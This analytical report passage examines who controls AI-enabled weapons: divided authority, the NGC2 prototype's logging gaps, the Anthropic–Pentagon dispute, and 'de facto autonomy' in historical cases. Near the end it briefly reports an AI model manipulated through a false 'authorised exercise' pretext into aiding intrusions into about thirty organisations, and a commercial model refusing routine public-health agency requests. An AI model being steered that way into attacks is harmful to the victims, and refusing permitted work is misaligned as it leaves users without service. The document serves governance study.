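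With twenty units that can each act alone, the army almost never fails to respond. But if each unit has a 1% chance of misusing its weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18, which means roughly one incident every five years. That rate would be intolerable for nuclear weapons, but many commanders would accept it for drone platoons with small explosive charges.

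Voting protects better than a single holder against both misuse and the failure of a proper order. If any two of five holders can authorize a launch, misuse takes two rogue holders, while a proper order fails only if at least four of the five are out of action. This requires five crews equipped to launch the same missiles and a network that survives an attack. Few armies would pay for that to control a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

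Most AI-enabled weapons resemble the last row. When seven holders each control a different step, a breakdown at any step can stop the attack, just as if all seven had to agree. If each step has a 5% chance of breaking down, the chance of at least one breakdown is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 0.30. Misuse at any step can also spoil the attack, just as if any of the seven could act alone. For example, a technician can quietly lower a confidence threshold without anyone's help. If each step has a 1% chance of misuse, the chance of misuse somewhere is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 0.07. These figures are a worst case because they assume that nobody further along notices the problem. Dividing the steps protects against misuse only where one holder checks another's work.

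### When both approvers make the same mistake

All of these figures assume that the holders fail independently. That may be roughly true of malice, since two officers seldom turn rogue at the same time, but it is much less true of honest mistakes, especially when both officers look at the same AI-generated assessment of the situation.

Suppose each of two approvers wrongly approves 1 per cent of targets. If their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly approve the same target with probability 0.0001. Now suppose a tenth of each approver's mistakes come from the picture they share, so both make them together. Shared mistakes then have probability 0.001 and each approver's separate mistakes 0.009. The probability that both wrongly approve a target is about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.0011, which is eleven times the figure for independent mistakes.

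Adding a third approver who looks at the same screen hardly helps, because the chance that all three are wrong can't fall below the 0.1 per cent that comes from shared mistakes. If half of the mistakes were shared, two approvers would both be wrong about 0.5 per cent of the time, half as often as one approver working alone.

In the river example, the brigade could require a second approval from an officer at division headquarters. If that officer sees the same still image under the same label, "tank, 87 per cent", a combine harvester that fools the software may well fool both approvers. A scout with binoculars who reports by radio would add far more, even if the scout held a lower rank and made more mistakes overall, because the scout would at least make different mistakes. But a scout may not be available, and waiting for one raises the chance that a proper order fails.

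Shared causes also make the right-hand column of the table unreliable. A jammer that blocks communications for every unit in a valley reduces twenty independent chances of responding to one.

### Who holds the parts in the United States

American law separates the bodies that prepare forces from those that use them. The services, such as the Army and the Air Force, recruit, train and equip forces. The regional commands, such as Central Command in the Middle East, direct them in operations and answer to the president through the defence secretary. A weapon's software therefore usually passes from a supplier to a service and then to a unit fighting under a regional command, though the arrangement varies by weapon.

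| Part of the weapon | Usual holder | What the holder can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplier, partly with data from the services | Which objects the weapon can recognise at all |
| Model | Supplier builds it; the Pentagon and its contractors test and install it | Which objects it confuses with one another |
| Confidence threshold | Supplier sets a default; service or unit software staff may adjust it | How many doubtful objects reach the operator |
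| Target list | Regional command and the headquarters below it | What the force attacks, and in what order |
| Software updates | Supplier writes them; a service official approves them | Any of the parts above except the commander's own priorities |
| Communications link | Service signal units, sometimes a commercial satellite company | Whether anyone can correct or stop the weapon |
| Firing | Crew serving under the regional command | Whether this particular attack goes ahead |

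The regional command chooses the targets and decides whether to fire, which is what people usually mean by control, and it bears responsibility for the attack. But suppliers and the military services have already determined much of what its officers see on the screen. A regional commander can refuse to use a drone that keeps misidentifying tractors as tanks, but normally can't retrain it.

The confidence threshold is the easiest part to overlook because it looks like a technical setting. Software staff therefore tend to manage it, yet it affects who gets attacked about as directly as a rule of engagement does. Unless the orders specify which post may change the threshold, anyone with the password can change it.

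One row of the table may also cover several companies. Newsinfo's Russian-language report *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил* says that General Atomics and Anduril are competing to build the airframe for the Air Force's planned uncrewed combat aircraft, while six companies develop the autonomy software. If one of these aircraft attacked the wrong target, investigators might have to work out whether the fault lay in the airframe maker's sensors, another company's software, or the integration of the two.

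### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star general that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of the buying and preparing that the services now do. Special Operations Command already has such powers and buys its own specialised equipment.

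At the start of December 2026 the command was still only a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the timetable its planners issued on 30 November. The planners intend to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this type needs authorisation in law. The planners wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

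Congress may well not act soon, or at all. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a four-star command for robot warfare into its version of the annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). But by December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported weak support for the idea in that bill.

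The money is also uncertain. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that the $350 billion defence version of that bill "is not going to happen", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. He thought a version with about $100 billion for defence had better prospects.

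If the command is created, it would probably take over training data, models and updates, which are near the top of the table, because its Pentagon-approved mission centres on working with industry to build and sustain large numbers of cheap drones. Regional commands would presumably keep their target lists and direct the crews that fire, though the planners have not published a full division of powers.

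The services would also keep a good deal of control. Newsinfo reports that the largest programmes, including the Air Force's combat aircraft and the Navy's MQ-25 and MQ-4C, stayed with the services when the Pentagon grouped its drone programmes in June. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would also set up its own component of the new command. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, expects friction. According to Newsinfo, he notes that "drone" covers everything from a $500 quadcopter to a $150 million surveillance aircraft, and that each service needs them for different jobs.

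A single headquarters would have one clear advantage for control. If it owned the recognition software for most small drones, a regional commander with a complaint about how the software identifies tractors would know whom to contact. A fix could then reach every unit at once, though so could a bad update. If the services keep their programmes and also create component commands, the reform would add another body to the already long list of those that share control.

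### A command system that kept no log

Dividing control of a weapon among many people works only if the software enforces the division. In September 2025, an Army official found that a new system failed to enforce it.

The system was a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, which links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, led the work under a $100 million contract, with partners including the data company Palantir. The prototype also transmitted orders to fire. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes Anduril's account of an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers used the prototype for 26 live howitzer missions.

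Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, set out the problems in an internal memorandum dated 5 September. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. Some applications from outside companies had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli advised the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

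Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes another passage, in which Chiulli saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. Anduril had boasted that it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the contract.

The companies and the Army disputed the impression the memorandum left, though not its main findings about access and logging. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army sort the weaknesses by urgency and reduce them. According to the technology site dev.ua, Army officials also said they had fixed the problems immediately.

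These replies are plausible, since a prototype is meant to expose faults. Chiulli did not report that anyone had misused the system, or that an ordinary user could order a howitzer to fire. But the two missing controls make each other worse. If every user can open everything, a clerk may be able to see, and perhaps alter, information that an artillery officer relies on. Without a log, nobody can tell afterwards whether the clerk did so. On paper, such a force has a separate holder for each step, as in the last row of the table, but in practice it has something closer to twenty holders who can each act alone.

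By August 2026 the Army was describing a stricter routine. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials said that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it in operations, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has also tested the system's defences. These steps address Chiulli's worry about unvetted software more directly than the worry about users, because even a program without flaws can give a user too much access.

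The Army has meanwhile given Anduril a larger role by choosing it to lead the common data layer on which the wider system will run, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Anduril for NGC2’s Common Data Baseline*. This gives a supplier lasting influence over how information reaches commanders.

### What a supplier can still control

The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic have fought in court since March 2026 over whether a supplier keeps any control of its software after delivering it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

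Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also believed that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

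On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

The Pentagon's main argument is about who decides in war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the two limits. By his account, those uses would have required the company's approval as well as the Pentagon's, and an unanswered call would have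 blocked them.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, backed the government in the appeal court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more broadly that a company able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can endanger operations without meaning any harm.

Amodei answered that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never tried to limit particular operations. He had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

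Lin found almost no evidence to support the fear of sabotage. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot alter the model or shut it down once Claude is running on military systems. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test any new model Anthropic trains to replace it before anyone uses it in operations. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically. The government's lawyers backed away from the claim that the company had a backdoor. On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and struck down the label the Pentagon had imposed under one of the two laws.

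The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the label under the other law and reached the opposite result. It had already refused in April to suspend that label while the case was pending. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

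Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the hearing in May. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could simply stop buying the model if it distrusted it.

On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security tasks (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority read the law as applying to what a company does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation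 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover nearly every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing by the full court likely because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending in early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department.

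The two courts applied different laws and focused on different stages of a model's development and use. Lin's findings deal mainly with a model already in use, over which Anthropic has no practical control. The majority in Washington worried about how the company designs the model beforehand, when a supplier does have influence. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the standard commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. The refusals did not require anyone at Anthropic to intervene, because they came from a version that had never been tailored to the agency's work. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice.

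The Pentagon's own tests at delivery should catch a model that refuses a routine task, but they are less likely to catch one that performs badly in a rare situation nobody thought to test. That would be true of any supplier's model. So Hegseth's phrase "veto power" overstates the control Anthropic had during operations, though a supplier still shapes what the military can do with the next version.

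Drone software could give suppliers a much larger share of control. Claude's fixed versions limited Anthropic's role after delivery, but Hegseth's plan for small drones depends on rapid, repeated updates. A supplier that writes those updates keeps some control over the weapon for as long as the war lasts, and could affect the fighting even without a backdoor. If a contract dispute halted updates for a week, the drones could be unable to recognise whatever the enemy had changed that week.

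## De facto autonomy: control in practice without authority on paper

A supplier that writes a drone's updates influences every attack the drone makes, but an officer with the right to refuse may still decide on each attack. Under de facto autonomy, that officer no longer decides in practice, even if orders still give them the authority to do so.

A unit gains de facto autonomy when its members attack a target that they were ordered to refer to their superiors. A machine gains it when its software decides whether to attack or what to attack, although the orders assign that choice to a person. "Decides" here means only that the machine's settings and sensor readings fix the outcome before anyone with the authority has chosen it, not that the machine weighs the decision as a pilot does.

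### What falls outside the definition

The members of a unit with de facto autonomy still report to headquarters, draw their ammunition from it and agree, if asked, that it has the final word. They differ in this from mutineers, who reject their superiors' right to command them, and from the leaders of a coup, who try to seize that right for themselves.

Initiative is harder to distinguish from de facto autonomy because the two can look identical from outside. Suppose the pilot in the river example strikes the tank without waiting for the duty officer. This is delegated control if the brigade's orders allow it when a target is about to escape, even if headquarters doesn't learn of the strike until morning. Otherwise it is de facto autonomy, even if the pilot destroys the right tank and the brigade commander approves afterwards, because approval doesn't change who made the decision.

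In a malfunction, the weapon stops working as its makers built it to. A missile with a broken fin may land in a village, but nobody decided that it should. Under the machine kind of de facto autonomy, the software works as built, but what it does differs from what the orders assume. The drone that follows the wrong vehicle out from behind the barn is a borderline case. Its tracker worked as trackers normally do, but the duty officer had approved an attack on one particular tank.

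Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, defines the machine kind broadly in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that if a system acts by default while a person supervises, any action it finishes before that person can intervene "was, in practice, taken without authority". This definition is too broad for the case of an Aegis captain who selects Auto-Special, because the captain has authorised the later shots in advance. But Oktenli is right about cases where orders require an operator to judge each shot and the weapon completes the shot before the operator can do so.

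De facto autonomy does not require defiance either. In September 2022 two Russian fighters met a British surveillance aircraft in international airspace. According to City AM's *Russia admits error after pilot ‘thought he had permission to shoot down’*, a Western defence source told the BBC that the Russian ground station had radioed words to the effect of "you have the target". One pilot took this as permission and fired a missile, which failed to lock on. The other pilot swore at him and protested, but the first pilot released a second missile, which fell from the wing. Russia had at first blamed a technical malfunction. If that account is accurate and the ground station did not mean to authorise an attack, the pilot made the ground station's decision while believing he was obeying it.

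### Aghion and Tirole's model

Economists have studied the same gap in companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority from real authority, meaning effective control over decisions. They argue that a boss who can overrule a subordinate at any time often lets the subordinate's decision stand because the subordinate knows more.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects and may also choose none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and each would find at least one of them very bad, so someone who has learned nothing prefers inaction to a blind pick. Each can make an effort to learn what every project is worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

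An informed superior picks the project that is best for the superior, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes a personal favourite and the superior accepts it. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and the subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

Suppose the duty officer at brigade has time to examine 10 of the night's 200 proposed targets properly, so *E* is 10/200, or 0.05, and the targeting staff know what they are looking at 90 per cent of the time, so *e* is 0.9.

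| Who is informed | What happens | Probability | Expected number out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty officer | The officer decides | *E* = 0.05 | 10 |
| Only the staff | The officer accepts the staff's proposal | (1 − *E*)*e* = 0.855 | 171 |
| Neither | No attack | (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) = 0.095 | 19 |

The staff in effect decide about 86 per cent of cases. No order has changed, and the duty officer signs every approval.

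All this assumes that the two sides want roughly the same thing. Aghion and Tirole measure this agreement with a number α, the share of the greatest possible benefit that the superior can expect from the subordinate's preferred option. They assume α is greater than zero, so accepting an unchecked proposal is on average better than doing nothing. If the best choice is worth 1 to the duty officer and α is 0.8, accepting the staff's unchecked proposals yields 0.05 + 0.855 × 0.8, or about 0.73 per target, before subtracting the officer's own effort. Refusing every proposal the officer hasn't examined yields 0.05, so on these figures it is sensible to approve proposals without checking them.

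The assumption is much less safe for weapons than for companies, because an attack on the wrong target can be far worse than no attack. Suppose a correct strike has a value of 1 and a wrong one a value of minus 20. Accepting a proposal unread then makes sense only if more than 20 in 21 proposals (about 95 per cent) are right. Below that, an officer who cannot check should refuse, and the staff lose their real authority. Refusing can also do harm, since the tank may go on to kill soldiers across the river. So when an officer approves proposals unread, the important question is what grounds the officer has for trusting them.

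Time pressure gives the subordinate more control in practice. In a version of the model where the superior checks only after receiving a proposal, the superior checks less carefully when the deadline is shorter, and does not check at all if they trust the subordinate enough. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate whose aims differ from the superior's might delay a proposal to leave less time for scrutiny, although a late proposal could arouse suspicion. Adding superiors does not always increase scrutiny, because if several share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the checking to the others.

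Real authority is hard to measure because no organisation chart shows it. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, adjusting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. They also suggest looking at whom people lobby. If battalion officers who want a strike call the brigade's software office before calling the duty officer, the software office probably makes the decision.

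In the model, subordinates make a proposal and wait for an answer. In several well-documented cases, however, subordinates acted without waiting or found a way to avoid asking.

### Two generals in Havana

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet air defenders in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Neither Moscow nor the Soviet commander on the island had ordered the attack.

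In May 1962, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, and Marshal Matvei Zakharov drew up a command structure that was simple on paper. Their *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* proposed putting every branch of the force under a single staff and one commander in chief. General Issa Pliyev received that post. His officers evidently thought the decision to shoot was his, because they tried to reach him first. But HistoryNet reports that some commanders believed they had a little leeway to fire on American planes if they sensed an attack coming.

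According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, unit commanders were demanding permission to destroy the plane, and General Stepan Grechko, Pliyev's deputy for air defence, did not know what to do. Pliyev, who had kidney disease, had gone to rest after a sleepless night. After watching the plane circle for more than an hour, Grechko and another deputy, General Leonid Garbuz, decided to propose shooting it down. When they telephoned Pliyev's headquarters, according to HistoryNet, an aide told them that he was unavailable, and they went ahead without him.

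Moscow learned of the decision only after the plane had been shot down. Malinovsky (1962) reported to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on 28 October that Soviet forces had shot it down with two missiles to keep its photographs out of American hands. That motive does not quite match a right to shoot when an attack seemed near, though the generals may have expected the photographs to guide an attack. The same day, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) told Pliyev that "you were too hasty", because a peaceful agreement was emerging. He also ordered the dismantling of the R-12 nuclear missiles.

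Malinovsky thus rebuked Pliyev for a shot that Pliyev had not ordered, consistent with the principle that commanders are responsible for what their subordinates do. He also criticized him for haste, a milder charge than usurping authority. It is uncertain how much authority the two deputies had. If Soviet practice let them stand in for a sick commander, or if their leeway was as wide as some officers believed, they may have acted within their rights. The more common reading is that they knew they needed Pliyev's consent. If so, they exercised de facto autonomy for one decision, then went back to obeying their superiors.

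Their decision was dangerous because the Soviet leadership was negotiating to avoid a war at the time. The generals knew the plane threatened to reveal Soviet positions, but from Havana they could not tell how the negotiations stood.

### The missile crew near Tehran

Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, flight PS752, minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defenders were on alert for retaliation.

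The orders were much clearer than in Cuba. FlightGlobal quotes the Iranian investigators as saying that operators who can't contact the coordination centre, and don't receive a command to fire, "are not authorised to fire". But the crew's Tor-M1, a short-range missile system, did not need a code or signal from the centre to launch, so the operator was able to fire without authority.

The investigators also reported that the system was misaligned by 105 degrees before the launch, so the crew misjudged where the airliner was coming from. According to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), the operator identified the object as a threat and notified command, but received no reply. Janes (2020) adds that the message never reached the coordination centre, which had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier and might have noticed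 the error. The investigators did not explain why the message failed to get through.

The Forensic Team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* concludes that the operator fired one missile, saw that it had not destroyed the aircraft and then fired another. Military experts told the Canadian government's investigators that crews often launch two missiles in quick succession and then check the result. If the analysis is right, this operator had a second chance to stop and again went ahead without permission.

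Canada's Forensic Team found no evidence that Iranian officials had ordered or planned the attack, but it doubted that the operator had been as isolated as Iran's account suggested. The crew had to consult its command to distinguish airliners from enemy aircraft, so it had very probably done so for earlier departures that morning. The team argued that a 105-degree misalignment should have been obvious to the people the crew consulted. Under *Command and Control Failures*, the team also criticized Iran for never showing where the missile unit sat within its air-defence hierarchy.

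This dispute affects who is to blame more than whether the case fits the definition. By Iran's own account, the operator made the decision himself, although orders reserved it for the coordination centre. But if commanders had overlooked strange bearings for hours, the story of one operator who broke the rules is also convenient for them.

Misidentification and de facto autonomy are separate failures here. If the centre had answered and wrongly approved the shot, the same people would have died with the chain of command working as designed. The orders also determine what a unit may do when it loses contact. An American air-defence unit may then decide for itself under its existing rules, whereas the Iranian crew's orders barred it from firing.

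### Talon Anvil and the meaning of self-defence

In 2021 The New York Times reported, based on interviews with people who had worked with Talon Anvil, that this secret American cell directing air strikes against the Islamic State frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. A communications failure does not explain the cell's conduct. The newspaper also reported that the cell had ordered a 2019 bombing in Syria that killed dozens of civilians.

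The cell had a good deal of formal authority. The Week's *NYT: Secret anti-ISIS strike cell showed reckless disregard for civilian casualties* reports that commanders had delegated the power to order strikes to the highest-ranking enlisted soldier from Delta Force, an Army special operations unit, on each of three daily shifts. The cell could use its own armed drones or call on crewed aircraft. Planned strikes had to go through time-consuming safeguards, while strikes in self-defence could go ahead faster. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), the central allegation officials made to the Times was that the cell improperly labelled numerous missions as self-defence, even when the targets were far from the fighting.

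People outside the cell learned of its shortcuts and objected. Some pilots refused to drop bombs on doubtful targets, Air Force intelligence analysts argued with the cell, and senior CIA officials complained to special operations leaders. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly in each year the cell operated and reached ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. That comparison alone does not show how much of the difference came from the cell's shortcuts and how much from fighting a different war against a different enemy.

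Much of the case against Talon Anvil comes from former insiders, and the military did not accept all of it. In May 2022 the Pentagon published the findings of an Army general's review of the 2019 strike, which cleared the ground force commander of violating the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The review covered only that strike and did not settle how the cell had used the self-defence label over several years.

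The cell had the right to order a strike that really protected soldiers under attack, but if its members labelled a planned strike as protective, they took a decision that the rules reserved for a slower process. This de facto autonomy is hard to see in any single record, because each strike has a lawful label and the name of someone authorised to order it. It can be detected only by comparing the label with the facts on the ground.

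The complaints also raise the question of whether the special operations leaders who received them understood what the cell was doing. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who approves through ignorance from one who knows enough to overrule a subordinate but holds back to encourage initiative. If the leaders understood and let the cell continue, its freedom came close to an unwritten delegation. The cell's autonomy would still be de facto because the written rules didn't grant it, but the leaders would be more responsible for the cell's actions than Pliyev was for a shot fired while he was resting.

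### Too many proposals to examine

A subordinate or a machine can therefore gain control because superiors have too little information, communication with them fails, or someone applies an exception to ordinary cases. AI affects all three routes, and not always for the worse.

Software that finds targets faster than people can review them weakens the superior. Suppose a new program raises the night's proposals at brigade from 200 to 2,000, while the duty officer can still examine only 10. *E* falls to 0.005. The share of cases in which the officer accepts someone else's choice rises only from about 86 to 90 per cent, but the number of such cases rises from 171 to about 1,791.

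AI can also help the superior. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that the agents turn their findings into options for commanders. If such a tool let the duty officer properly examine 100 of the original 200 proposals, *E* would be 0.5 and the staff's share would fall to 45 per cent.

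In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed superior knows what each option is worth. But an officer who reads one program's summaries of another program's proposals may review a hundred and still know only what the summaries contain. The Pentagon said that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be accurate even if real authority shifts to the agents, because they help determine which options a commander sees. Commanders may also approve these options in a hurry, which makes their formal right to refuse even less effective.

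One of Aghion and Tirole's main arguments for leaving subordinates alone fails for machines. Human subordinates put less effort into finding good proposals if they expect a superior to overrule them, so the initiative gained by giving up some control can outweigh the loss. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that a company that chooses its size well will deliberately overload its bosses, because an overloaded boss can't interfere with everyone. A targeting program will propose just as many targets tomorrow no matter how many the duty officer refuses tonight, so the brigade gains no initiative by leaving the program's proposals unchecked.

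Networked software also makes it harder for subordinates to withhold information. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ from the superior's may hold back information that would help the superior overrule a proposal. If every drone's video reaches brigade automatically, a battalion can no longer leave out the awkward parts, although someone at brigade still has to watch the video.

### Marines cut off from headquarters

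A unit that lost contact with its commanders used to have less information as well as less supervision. The Iranian missile crew lacked the data on civilian flights that its superiors could obtain. AI that runs on a unit's own equipment could supply some of the missing information. A program that compared radar tracks with flight plans might have recognised PS752 as an airliner, or warned the crew that its bearings were wrong. A similar program can also help an isolated unit find and rank targets that it has no authority to attack.

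The U.S. Marine Corps is testing AI for units in this position. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined ten military and intelligence projects in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 14 October 2026. The uses it examined include automatic target recognition and agentic AI. One project is a network of AI agents for Marine battalions and smaller units, according to *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), a November article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The agents are meant to help with decisions in fast-moving combat, when resources are short and there is no contact with command.

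The Corps has practical reasons to want this. Defense One (2026) notes that for two decades American forces mostly operated in the Middle East against opponents who could not disrupt their critical communications. They could not count on that against China or Russia. The Corps tests its data-sharing effort, Project Dynamis, with communications "degraded or denied". The U.S. Marine Corps says the project's team has also worked on giving lower-level units access, when bandwidth is limited, to data from Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing imagery and supporting command.

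Help with decisions is not permission to fire, and the news agency's article does not describe any transfer of engagement authority to the agents. Whether de facto autonomy follows will depend on the orders that go with them. Imagine a battalion that loses contact with the division headquarters that must approve attacks near a town:

- The orders may give the battalion commander that authority after thirty minutes of silence. An attack on the agents' advice is then delegated control, however badly it turns out.
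- The orders may require the battalion to wait. A commander who attacks anyway takes division's decision, much as the Iranian operator took the coordination centre's.
- A commander who has been told to wait may also be short of time, and accept the agents' list without examining it. The battalion then takes a decision from division, and the software in turn largely determines what the battalion attacks.

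The Marines' published strategy deals with only part of this. Their plan for ground forces up to 2040 keeps humans in the chain of decision-making, according to Washington Examiner's *Marines confronted with catch-22 over new AI with human control strategy* (2026). That guards against a machine deciding alone, but it does not determine which human decides. A captain could attack without the general's required permission, and a human would still have made the decision.

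The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines call for "real-time monitoring" of its AI, but headquarters cannot do this while a unit has no link. At best, it can read the unit's records once contact returns. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers GAO's survey of one official from each of the ten projects. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. The coverage does not show how the official from the Marine project answered.

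According to GAO, a central Pentagon office issues guidance on responsible AI and the services carry it out. That office's division for responsible AI was authorized to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ. The Marine Corps will therefore probably have to make sure itself that the agents keep a usable record of the proposals they made when nobody above the battalion could see them.

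### Exceptions that software can stretch

Members of Talon Anvil had to apply the self-defence label to each strike themselves, and pilots and analysts who disagreed could object. Software could apply such a label automatically. Suppose a program scores the threat each suspected fighter poses to friendly troops, and the rules allow an immediate attack above a certain threshold. Whoever sets the threshold decides which strikes qualify as self-defence. Lowering it could reclassify hundreds of planned strikes as self-defence without anyone having to misdescribe any of them.

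An outsider may also trick a machine into misapplying an exception. Oktenli describes a cyberattack, disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked attacker passed off its requests to an AI model as part of an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work in an attempt to break into roughly thirty organisations. Officials attributed a similar method to Talon Anvil in Syria, where prohibited actions were relabelled to fit a permitted category, but at least some of the pilots who received the relabelled orders refused to carry them out.

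Oktenli also warns that a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks permissible. Suppose a drone's orders allow it to approach suspected enemy positions, follow anyone it finds there, and defend itself if shot at. It flies towards a group of soldiers, follows them until they open fire, and fires back. Each step was within its orders, so checking the steps one at a time would find nothing wrong, yet nobody with engagement authority decided to attack those soldiers.

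Software could also make an exception harder to abuse. A simple program could compare every claim of self-defence with the position of the nearest friendly troops and, on the same day, flag a strike forty kilometres away from them. Talon Anvil's critics had to argue about individual strikes, and a running count of such cases would have given them a much stronger complaint. The complaint would still have gone to the same special operations leaders, who would have had to decide whether they wanted the cell to stop.

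## Ukraine's drone units: buying, altering and directing weapons locally

Ukraine's drone units choose many of their own drones, rebuild them near the front and fly them with guidance software from private companies, so headquarters has given up some control over the weapons. It still gets a detailed record of what they hit, because the government counts the hits that units can prove on video and rewards the units with credit for more equipment.

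### Who controls what

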